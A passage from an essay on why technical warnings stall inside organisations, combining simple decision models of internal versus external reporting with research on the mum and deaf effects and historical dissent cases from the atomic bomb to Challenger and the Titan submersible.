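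The model also suggests why fear might affect whether people report but not where. If an employee becomes more afraid of retaliation for any kind of report, both costs rise together, so reporting becomes less attractive but the comparison between inside and outside stays the same. Seriousness can change that comparison. Doubling *V* to 200 in the first situation makes reporting inside worth 15 and going outside worth 42, so the employee goes outside. This happens only because the outside recipient is more likely to fix the problem. That isn't always the case, which may be one reason studies of seriousness disagree.

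It isn't true for Mara, since few outside recipients could settle her disagreement with her manager about the power-grid test. Her *p*<sub>out</sub> might be well below 0.40.

These quantities are the employee's own estimates, which may be wrong. The model can include moral motives, since *V* may consist entirely of harm to strangers and *c* may include guilt about harming colleagues. But it can't describe someone who thinks speaking up is a duty whatever the consequences.

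### How an internal report can expose a later leaker

Most people who go outside report internally first, although the table shows the choice as a single decision. The employer learns from the internal report who is worried and why. If the same concern later appears in a newspaper, that person is the obvious suspect, however carefully the reporter protects the source.

Suppose the internal channel has a 10 percent chance of success and an intermediary can keep the cost of going outside at 20. If that protection still works after an internal report, trying inside first and going outside only if it fails is worth

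0.10 × 100 − 5 + 0.90 × 20 = 23,

which is better than the 20 from going straight outside. But if the internal report gives the employee away, the cost of going outside returns to 38, and trying inside first is worth only

0.10 × 100 − 5 + 0.90 × 2 = 6.8.

An employee without any particular complaint about the internal channel still does better by skipping it. No study mentioned here tests whether employees reason this way, but this incentive would give even people who trust their managers a reason to leak before reporting internally.

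Mara can no longer talk to a reporter anonymously, because her manager has already heard her argument about repeated attempts and would recognise it in a news story. A colleague who had noticed the same thing and never mentioned it could talk to a reporter at less risk, and Mara might get the blame. Even if the employer had a legitimate reason to look for the source, for example because the story also revealed trade secrets, the staff who had argued their case openly would be the first suspects.

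### Is it riskier to report internally?

AIWI warns that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people who report do so internally and would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting externally carried the same risk.

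Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 95 percent of them use an internal channel, as in the federal survey. Employers retaliate against 100 of them, 90 of whom reported internally.

| | People who reported | Cases of retaliation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an internal channel | 950 | 90 | 9.5% |
| Went only outside | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Internal reporters account for 90 percent of the retaliation, but each faces less than half the risk of someone who reported only to outsiders. The risks would be equal if internal reporters accounted for 95 percent of the retaliation. If "over 90 percent" meant 97 percent, about 10 percent of internal reporters would face retaliation, compared with 6 percent of those who went only outside.

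The answer also depends on who counts as an internal whistleblower. The 95 percent includes people who reported both inside and outside. If Kohn and colleagues counted only people who reported solely inside, the right comparison is with the 80 percent of federal employees who did the same. Ninety cases among 800 people is a risk of about 11 percent, compared with 5 percent for ten cases among the other 200. The statistic would then support AIWI's warning. Federal employees may also differ from corporate ones, and legal cases leave out people who suffered retaliation but never brought a claim.

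Studies that compare internal and external whistleblowers suggest that those who go outside fare worse. India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, an interview with a researcher who studied 394 whistleblowers, reports that 69 percent of the internal whistleblowers and about 84 percent of the external ones were fired or forced to resign or retire. Dworkin and Baucus also found more extensive retaliation against external whistleblowers, although everyone in their sample had lost their job.

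Neither comparison shows that going outside caused the extra retaliation. An employee who tells a manager, gets fired and then calls a regulator may count as an external whistleblower, even though the employer was punishing the internal report. Such studies are also likely to miss anonymous sources whom nobody identified, which would make going outside look more dangerous than it is.

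## Why do technical warnings stall inside organisations?

A technical warning can stall even if the employer never punishes anyone for raising it. Unlike a report of fraud, Mara's warning about the power-grid test is a forecast, so she and her manager can study the same records and still disagree.

Suppose a serious accident would cost 20 times as much as a delay that prevents it. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 5 percent. An engineer who puts the chance at 10 percent will want to wait, while a manager who puts it at 2 percent will want to go ahead. They might instead agree on the chance but not on the cost. If the manager counts only the company's own losses, and these are five times the cost of the delay, even a 10 percent risk looks worth taking. An outside expert could help with a disagreement about the chance of an accident, but whose losses count is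 more a matter for a regulator or legislator.

The decision-maker also often has less technical expertise than the person giving the warning. A director who can't follow the argument about independent attempts has to judge the warning by other things, such as whether Mara has been right before and whether her colleagues agree with her.

### Staff who keep quiet

The mum effect is people's reluctance to pass bad news to those above them. In most software-project experiments on this effect, students read about a troubled project and rate how willing they would be to tell their boss.

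Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, ran three such experiments. In the first, 155 students imagined finding a serious bug in software their company had to deliver in a week. Depending on the version, the software controlled radiation treatment and the bug would kill patients, or it managed people's savings and the bug would bankrupt them. Park also varied how many users the bug would affect. The table shows the average willingness to report the bug, on a scale from 1 to 7.

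| Effect of the bug | One in a billion users | 99 percent of users |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.14 | 6.26 |
| Bankruptcy | 4.71 | 5.89 |

Students' willingness to report a bug rose by a little over one point when it harmed almost everybody instead of almost nobody. The increase was modest for such a large difference in harm, partly because students who had nothing to lose were fairly willing to report even a practically harmless bug. We can also learn little from the experiment about real technical disputes, where the question is more likely to be whether a risk is 2 percent or 10 percent.

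In the second experiment, 159 students were given a scenario in which they found defects in either their own code or a supplier's, with either one month or twelve left before delivery. They could lose their jobs if a delay turned out to be their fault. Park, Im and Keil (2008) conclude in the published version of *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* that people report more readily when an outside supplier is to blame. A tight deadline affected reporting only indirectly, by making people more likely to think that someone should report the problem and that it was their own job to do so.

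The third experiment is the most useful for employers. Park told 250 students that they had found a small bug in a contractor's work, and varied three facts about their company: whether it had decentralised decisions and formal feedback channels, whether the project manager welcomed bad news, and whether top managers resembled the participant in age, gender and ethnicity. All three affected how pointless or dangerous speaking up seemed, but the manager's attitude mattered most. Park's coefficients imply that a manager who welcomed bad news instead of rejecting it raised willingness to report by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Decentralised decisions and formal channels, which included a web-based reporting system, together raised it by only about 0.2.

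All of this concerns what students said they would do, and such answers can be unstable, as one replication shows. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage a failed project would do and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly. It again found that people who thought someone should report the bad news felt more responsible for doing it, though only for reports inside the organisation. But people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, whereas in the original they were less reluctant. Seeing a project as riskier also didn't reliably make people think that someone should report its problems. The original result on responsibility is probably the better guide, because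 Park found in all three experiments that responsibility made people more willing to report, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact coefficients.

Employees may also stay silent about a problem because many of them know about it. If six engineers on Mara's team have noticed the flaw in the test, each may assume that another has mentioned it. Maryland Smith Research (2019), a business school's research news service, describes a survey of 132 employees and their managers at an electronics company and two experiments, one with 163 students and one with 440 working adults. The more people knew about a problem, the less willing each of them was to raise it. This held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe and whether they expected speaking up to help, so protecting employees from retaliation would not be enough to end this kind of silence.

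As a result, bad news reaches senior managers slowly. Keil, Smith and colleagues note in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* that senior managers may take weeks, months or even years to become fully aware that a large project has gone wrong.

### Managers who hear and carry on

The deaf effect occurs when decision-makers receive bad news but fail to act on it. Researchers study it by putting participants in the manager's position.

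*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes an experiment in which an auditor reported serious trouble with a project. Participants found the warning more relevant when the auditor was credible than when the auditor had a reputation for raising false alarms (a detail given in Sarens and Nuijten, 2016, *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*). Those who found the warning relevant were more willing to change course.

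Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, asked 105 students to decide whether to launch a system or hold it for more testing. The experiment varied whether it was the reporter's job to raise such problems. Both this and the reporter's credibility affected how relevant the warning seemed. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, likewise found that people tended to ignore bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job didn't include reporting it. Men were more likely than women to ignore it, because they saw less risk and were more willing to take it. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, adds that managers are more likely to carry on if they overestimate their control over the outcome or see their workplace as highly political.

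These are reasonable shortcuts for a busy manager, but they work against anyone who warns about unlikely disasters. Suppose an engineer objects only when the chance of an accident is 10 percent, always estimates that chance correctly, and is overruled every time. After five such warnings, the chance that no accident has happened is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, and the engineer will probably look like someone who raises false alarms despite having made no mistakes.

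Whether a manager heeds a warning also depends on their relationship with the person giving it. In *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, a scenario experiment with 93 accounting students in Belgium, an auditor warned the owner of an insurance company's software project to change course. Some participants read that the auditor was a trusted partner who helped projects succeed, and others that he was an opponent who liked to expose failures. Support from top management made no overall difference to whether participants heeded him. It helped when they saw him as an opponent, but may have backfired when they saw him as a partner. Going over a manager's head could therefore damage a good working relationship without making the warning more persuasive. A gentler approach, such as mentioning what other people usually do, may work better. In *Nudging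 with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, managers were more likely to heed warnings that did this, especially if they came from a partner.

Good credentials don't guarantee that a warning will be heeded either. Sarens and Nuijten studied eleven real cases in which managers did not hear, ignored or overruled an internal auditor, whose job is to give such warnings. But the auditors chose the cases themselves, and the standard definition of the deaf effect, which Sarens and Nuijten quote, covers only decisions "to continue a failing course of action", so it excludes managers who reject a mistaken warning. Researchers can write an experimental scenario in which the project is failing, but a real manager has to work out whether it is.

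### Different failures, different remedies

When staff keep quiet, the people in charge don't know there is a problem. They may be telling the truth when they later say nobody told them, and a reporter's call may be the first they hear of it. Employers can reduce this failure by making reporting safer and easier, and above all by having managers ask for bad news and respond well to it.

Better reporting channels don't help much if managers dismiss the warnings they receive. Suppose half of all justified warnings reach the person who decides, and that person acts on a fifth of those, so a tenth of justified warnings lead to action. A hotline that delivered every justified warning would double that to a fifth, but most would still be dismissed. To do better, the company would need someone with enough expertise to judge the argument and enough independence to tell the manager when it is right.

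The two problems also make each other worse. Staff who see a manager brush off a colleague's warning learn that speaking up isn't worth the effort. Once most of them stop objecting, the next person who does seems to be alone, which makes the objection easier to dismiss.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

Sometimes everyone knows about a problem, discusses it openly and still gets used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers see something the design did not predict and formally recognise it as a possible danger. They investigate, find reasons to think the risk is acceptable, and go ahead. If nothing bad happens, they come to expect what they saw, and they judge the next surprise against this new baseline.

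Mara's company could go through the same steps. Suppose a later model breaks into the simulated network in 21 percent of attempts, just above the 20 percent threshold for extra safeguards. The team finds that some of the break-ins relied on an unrealistic weakness in the simulation, and grants an exception. Nothing goes wrong after the release. The next model reaches 24 percent, and someone argues that this is only slightly worse than the last one, which caused no problems. By the time a model reaches 30 percent, hardly anyone compares the result with the original 20 percent threshold.

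At each step the team looked at the evidence and recorded its reasons. Vaughan's central argument was that people at NASA were mostly following the rules. A compliance office might therefore find nothing wrong. An engineer who accepted 21 and 24 percent would also find it hard to explain why 30 is too high.

A release without an accident is some evidence of safety, but usually not much. Suppose a team initially thinks the risk of an accident per release is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. After five releases without an accident, the probability that the risk is 1 percent rises only from 50 to about 62 percent. People who have watched five successes in a row will probably feel much more confident than that.

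Engineers normally accept some anomalies, because complex systems constantly produce them and a company that stopped work for each one would finish very little. Accepting an anomaly is easier to defend if the team understands its cause and sets a limit in advance beyond which it will stop work. The main sign of trouble is that the team raises the limit whenever a result exceeds it.

### Who has to prove what

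The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has to prove their case. Suppose a company wants a system to fail in fewer than 5 percent of uses, and 20 tests produce no failures. If the team that wants to release the system has to show that it is safe, 20 tests are too few. A system that fails 10 percent of the time would still pass all 20 about 12 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent or more, with the usual 95 percent confidence, would take 59 tests without a failure. But if the engineer who objects has to show that the system is unsafe, the objection fails because the tests produced no failures.

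The burden of proof can shift to the person raising a concern without anyone deciding that it should. Before the first release, the team has to explain why the system is ready. Once several releases have succeeded and a launch date is public, going ahead is the default, and anyone who wants to wait has to explain why this time is different. The manager may believe the standard hasn't changed, because the company is still asking for evidence.

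Proving a problem is especially hard for someone who doesn't control the testing. To show that repeated attempts make the model more dangerous, Mara would need to run the power-grid test again, giving the model ten attempts each time. That requires computers and staff time, which her manager can refuse on the grounds that she hasn't shown there is a problem.

Employers can't promise to prove that everything is safe, because nobody can prove that a risk is zero. Even ruling out a failure rate of 0.1 percent would take almost 3,000 tests without a failure. If employers had to answer every objection with that much evidence, any employee could stop any project. It makes more sense to demand stronger proof of safety where a failure would be catastrophic or irreversible than where the company could quickly fix it.

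### What professional codes ask of engineers

Engineers who lose such an argument may feel they still have a duty to the public. Under the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association, engineers who are overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". They must also keep their employer's information confidential unless the law or the code allows them to disclose it.

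The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, tells members to report signs of risks that might cause harm. In its code, it accepts that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing. But it asks members to assess the situation carefully before reporting, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful".

Neither code sets a threshold for how likely an accident must be before it counts as a danger, so Mara and her manager could read the same code and reach different conclusions. The codes also have little force over most software staff, who don't need a licence to work and may not belong to either body. They matter more as a statement of what colleagues expect of each other. An engineer who takes a concern to an outside authority can point out that the profession sometimes requires it, even if the employer sees it as disloyal.

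This also helps explain why staff turn to professional peers at other companies or universities. A former colleague can follow Mara's calculation, has no stake in the release date and may have met the same problem elsewhere. To people used to conferences and peer review, asking one for a second opinion hardly feels like going outside the organisation. Mara could ask about repeated attempts in general terms, without naming the model or giving the result.

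A peer who hears only the general version can confirm that the calculation is correct, but would need the test logs to tell whether the attempts are independent. Mara probably can't share those without breaching her contract. The peer may also mention the conversation to someone else, perhaps as "people there are worried about the power-grid test". Her request for advice could then start a rumour about the company.

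### When overruling a warning is reasonable

An employer can hear an objection, consider it and go ahead without suppressing it. The objector may know more about one component but less about the rest of the system, or about the harm a delay would do to people who need the product.

Famous disasters make overruled warnings seem right more often than they are. Suppose a company overrules 200 warnings, each with a 2 percent chance of coming true. It should expect about four accidents, and after each one investigators will find a memo warning of it. Hardly anyone will read the other 196 memos. The four memos alone don't show that managers hid the danger, or that they should have acted on those warnings in particular.

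The managers were not necessarily right. If an accident is more than 50 times as bad as a delay, the company should have delayed even for a 2 percent risk, and it made the wrong decision all 200 times. An employer can therefore be honest and open to argument but still dangerously wrong.

Suppression means keeping the objection from the people who need to weigh it, for example by deleting test results or threatening the person who raised it. It can also happen by omission. If Mara's manager tells the directors that the model passed with 14 percent and leaves out the dispute about repeated attempts, they will approve the release without knowing there was anything to decide. The manager might think the objection too weak to mention, or might not want to bring them bad news.

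## What happened when scientists and engineers dissented in the past?

Scientists and engineers have had many real disputes like Mara's fictional one with her manager. Some of them left memos, petitions and testimony, and later investigations and experiments showed how much of what they said was right.

### The atomic bomb, 1945

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked on the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that by the spring of 1945, when Germany was nearly beaten, "it was not clear what we were working for". He now feared that using the bomb on Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union, although in January 1944 he had argued that the public would not understand the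 bomb's power unless someone used it in the war, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a short history from a US government archive.

Szilard wrote a memorandum to President Roosevelt, who died before seeing it. He then got an appointment at the White House, where President Truman's secretary sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes told him that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said Russia had no uranium. Szilard answered that so large a country very probably had low-grade ore, which would be enough. Byrnes also thought the bomb might make Russia easier to deal with. Whether Szilard had gone outside internal channels is debatable, because Byrnes held no office but represented Truman on the committee considering how to use the bomb. Groves called the visit a grave breach of security because Szilard had given Byrnes a secret document.

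Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, responded by setting up a committee under the physicist James Franck to discuss the question. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to ban such weapons. It proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Compton also sat on a panel of four scientists advising the government, with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel concluded on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

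Szilard then drafted a petition to Truman. The first version, dated 3 July, asked him not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. A milder version dated 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), got 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. Two lists in the same government file as the petition sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

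Some colleagues, above all Franck, insisted on sending the petition through the regular channels. Szilard feared that someone would file it away until the war was over, but he gave in. Compton forwarded it on 24 July, and Groves received it the next day and kept it until 1 August, when Truman was at a conference in Germany. Truman was at sea when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Nuclear Museum explains that Groves thought the scientists' meddling would undermine the project and its secrecy. Groves had also been looking into Szilard. On 4 July he asked a British official for information about him, on the grounds that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly with security (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence*).

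Compton had also asked for a poll, and the results show how much a summary can leave out, even inside an organisation. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported the votes of 150 people.

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
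| Demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Compton told the army that the second option was "strongly favored" and matched his own preference. It received the most votes, but not a majority. The phrase "military demonstration in Japan" could mean either a harmless explosion or an attack on a naval base. A critic of the bombing could say that 83 percent wanted a demonstration before full use or instead of it, while a supporter could say that 61 percent accepted some kind of military action in Japan.

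No scientist took the dispute to the press before Hiroshima. When Szilard tried to publish the petition afterwards, the army classified it as secret, and an officer explained that it might lead readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project. It stayed secret until 1957. The Franck Report came out in May 1946, after the army asked for eight changes, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

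Franck and colleagues correctly expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. They were also right about Russian uranium, and Groves was wrong. But they thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, and the army tested one of about that size five weeks later. They also called the bomb a million times more destructive than a "rocket bomb", and the army's censor changed the figure to a thousand. A German V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive, so the correct figure was closer to 20,000.

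Their main argument is much harder to judge. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, but by then the Soviet Union had also declared war on it. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the bomb, which weakens the argument that keeping it hidden would have delayed the arms race. Later events can't settle whether the petition was right, because its signers conceded that atomic attacks might be effective and objected to them on moral grounds.

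### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors, 1971 to 1973

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Researchers in Idaho tested this between November 1970 and March 1971 on a small model with an electric heater instead of nuclear fuel. Steam pressure unexpectedly kept the emergency water out, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*.

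The laboratory worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the tests, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had caused the leak. The model's core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and water flowed through it differently, so the result was worrying but hardly conclusive. The AEC set up a task force and meanwhile tried to keep the tests secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC published interim rules for emergency cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, has published a history that is fairly critical of how the AEC handled the tests.

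The AEC's regulatory staff took the tests seriously, but they thought that further research would soon settle the matter and that the existing designs had enough margin for error in the meantime. News of the tests got out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded two years earlier, called the interim rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and critics of nuclear power demanded the shutdown of all eleven plants then operating. According to the NRC, scientists at the AEC's laboratories had some of the same doubts but did not endorse the group's alarming language.

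The AEC held public hearings on 135 days over a year and a half, beginning in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked with the Union, explain that the Union provided the technical analysis for a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The hearings produced a public record of more than 22,000 pages and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim rules. People no longer had to rely on the Union's account of what the laboratory staff thought.

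A scientist at the Idaho laboratory later resigned to join the Union. In a letter to the AEC's head, reproduced as *AEC Letter*, the scientist complained that the AEC had adopted the laboratory's computer methods while ignoring its reports on their limitations. These methods were the best available but had not been properly checked against experiments. The scientist also suggested halting all nuclear plant construction until the safety questions were resolved, so in this case the stronger demand came from an insider.

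Plaintiffs in a lawsuit claimed that the AEC had ignored its own advisory committee and the heads of its cooling research, and they asked a court to stop plants from running under the interim rules (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). The court refused to make the AEC shut down twenty plants or reduce their power (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975). By then the AEC had issued a final rule with what the NRC calls small but important changes. One of them lowered the highest permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C).

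The best evidence on who was right came from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small working reactor in Idaho that the AEC had planned since the early 1960s and repeatedly delayed. Before the first test with nuclear fuel, in 1978, a computer model predicted that the fuel could reach 1,350°F, according to the Idaho National Laboratory. Time reported that it peaked at 960°F. In a harsher test described in an NRC report, engineers prevented an early burst of cooling that had helped in earlier tests, and the tubes reached 1,479°F before the emergency water cooled them. That peak was still more than 700°F below the legal limit.

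*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) concluded that the core stayed much cooler than people had initially expected, and that the emergency system worked even when engineers had partly disabled it. Little of the water escaped through the break. But the review also found that computer models still could not calculate the early cooling well. The Idaho dissenters were therefore right that the methods were unreliable, although the errors mostly overstated the danger.

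Henry Kendall of the Union called the 1978 test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2 percent of the output of a typical plant. Linebarger answered this kind of objection with an analysis suggesting that a large commercial reactor would probably benefit from the same early cooling. That is reassuring, but the analysis also depends on computer models, and no commercial reactor has ever had the kind of sudden, large pipe break in dispute. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

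In 1971, the laboratory staff mostly objected that nobody had shown the system worked. They were right, though an unproven system may still work. The case for shutting down the plants depended on a stronger claim, that they were too dangerous to run, which later tests did not support. The AEC made that claim easier to believe by hiding the earlier test results. If it had published them and explained the tests' limits, the public would have had less reason to suspect the worst.

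### San Francisco's BART trains, 1972

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, was supposed to run its trains largely by computer. Two of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang and Max Blankenzee, worried about the development of the train controls. They told their managers in person and in writing, and the answer was "don't make trouble", according to the encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*. A third engineer, Robert Bruder, found that managers ignored reports of sloppy work by contractors.

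In November 1971, the three engineers went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. A board member counts as an internal channel, and the engineers wanted to keep the matter inside BART. In Friedlander's *Case Three Engineers vs BART*, Hjortsvang calls the approach a last attempt to get management's attention. Helix told the press, which Hjortsvang says was the worst thing he could have done.

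At a public board meeting in late February 1972, a consulting engineer, Edward Burfine, presented the criticisms, and BART's engineering contractors defended their work. The Online Ethics Center, which collects cases in engineering ethics, notes that the sources disagree about whether Helix or the dissenting engineers had hired Burfine. They also disagree about whether the board backed its managers by ten votes to two or eight to two. The board heard both sides, but the dissenting engineers were still anonymous, so they could not answer questions about their evidence.

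Helix listened to the engineers when their managers would not, but the engineers lost the confidentiality they had asked for. BART's managers identified them and forced them out within about a week of the meeting. The engineers sued for $885,000 and eventually settled for $75,000.

BART opened in September 1972. Three weeks later, a train failed to slow down at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. In *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, Friedlander traced the accident to a faulty crystal oscillator, a small part of the automatic speed control. The article also describes two wider investigations. One concluded that the control system was not completely safe, and the other found that several circuits could fail together and prevent the system from detecting a train. Friedlander concluded that BART would have to redesign parts of the system before it could run a full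 service safely.

The engineers were right that something was wrong with the train controls and how BART had developed them. They do not seem to have predicted the faulty oscillator, but this doesn't count much against them, because they were criticising a way of working that would let all sorts of faults through. Such a broad warning is also easier to confirm, though, since a braking fault, a signal fault or a door that opened at speed would all have seemed to prove them right.

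### The space shuttle Challenger, 1985 to 1986

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between sections of a booster, the second as a backup for the first. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that hot gas had damaged both rings in one joint. On 31 July, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if the same thing happened in a "field joint", which connected the booster's main sections, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. According to the text published by the Online Ethics Center, he wrote that the result of a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

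Boisjoly argued in the memo that the second ring might not respond fast enough as the joint opened, though people often remember it as a warning about cold weather. He wanted the company to make an official team responsible for the problem and give it top priority, because the existing team was unofficial, but he didn't ask NASA to stop flying. He thought Thiokol had wrongly accepted that flights could continue while it looked for a solution, an example of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. The shuttle flew safely five more times in the next six months.

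NASA knew about the weakness too. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), NASA had listed the rings since 1982 among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it also imposed a formal restriction on launches, but waived it for each later flight.

On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, the overnight forecast was 18°F (−8°C). In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly explains in *Telecon Meeting* that he had inspected the boosters from the previous coldest launch, a year earlier, and seen that a large amount of hot gas had got past the seals. The engineers set the limit at that launch's temperature, the lowest in NASA's experience, and had no calculation to show that the joint would fail below it.

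NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, partly because gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly later testified that they asked him to quantify his concern and he said he couldn't. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight because a seal in a field joint had failed. All seven people on board were killed.

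The engineers had the records to make a stronger argument than the one they made that evening. They had compared only the flights with damage, some cold and some warm. When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident included the flights without damage, it was clear that damage was more common on colder flights.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damaged or leaking O-rings |
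|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding all four of the coldest flights among the seven with problems would have been about 1 in 300. This calculation would have answered the objection about the warm launch, although the managers could not have used it to estimate how likely an accident was, since none of the seven problems had destroyed a shuttle. Neither side combined the numbers in time, though both had access to them.

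Nobody took the concern outside before the accident. There had been six months to do so after the memo, but hardly any time after the teleconference. Boisjoly gave the memo to the Commission afterwards, and Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) recounts that colleagues shunned him and he had to leave the company. His two warnings were unusually accurate. The memo identified the part that would fail, and on the night before the launch he and his colleagues identified the conditions under which it would fail.

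### OceanGate's Titan submersible, 2018 to 2023

David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 he wrote an inspection report that listed the vessel's safety problems. According to his later court filing, he complained that nobody had scanned the hull for hidden flaws, and that the manufacturer had certified the viewing window to only 1,300 metres, about a third of the depth of the wreck. OceanGate relied on acoustic sensors to detect cracks in the hull, but Lochridge argued that these might give only milliseconds of warning.

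OceanGate fired him. In court, the company argued that he was not an engineer, had refused to accept the chief engineer's assurances about the hull, and had disclosed confidential information. He had complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, which also handles retaliation complaints. The two sides settled the lawsuit, and he dropped the complaint. In March 2018, more than three dozen people in the submersible industry signed a letter to OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, warning that the company's experimental approach could have "catastrophic" consequences. They wanted Rush to have an independent body test and certify the design. Rush thought such certification held back innovation.

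Titan reached the Titanic about a dozen times in 2021 and 2022. In June 2023 it imploded on the way down, killing Rush and four others. Rush had evidently believed in his vessel, but the US Coast Guard's report blamed him for ignoring repeated warnings (Deliso, 2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). The investigators concluded that the accident was preventable and that the main causes included inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection (Sea Technology, *USCG Report*). Lochridge told their hearing in 2024 that an accident had been "inevitable" (Michigan Public, 2025).

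He was right about the most important points, but the hull he inspected was not the one that imploded. OceanGate found a crack in the first hull in 2019 and built another, so his report could not have identified the second hull's flaws, although he had correctly seen that the company might not find such flaws. The sensors also did better than he expected. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), during the 2022 expedition, almost a year before the implosion, they produced data that OceanGate should have analysed and acted on but did not.

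OSHA never properly followed up Lochridge's complaint. According to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*, investigators believed that if it had, OceanGate might have followed the regulations or given up its Titanic trips. OSHA had legal powers, but it was mainly equipped to decide whether an employer had punished someone unlawfully. The Coast Guard knew more about submersibles, but OSHA did not act as the effective intermediary that Lochridge's concern needed.

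### A warning that was too high

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) funded. In 1969 they argued publicly that if everyone in the United States received the radiation dose the AEC permitted, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. Gofman called the AEC's standards "legalized murder". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that people found the claims especially credible because both scientists were insiders.

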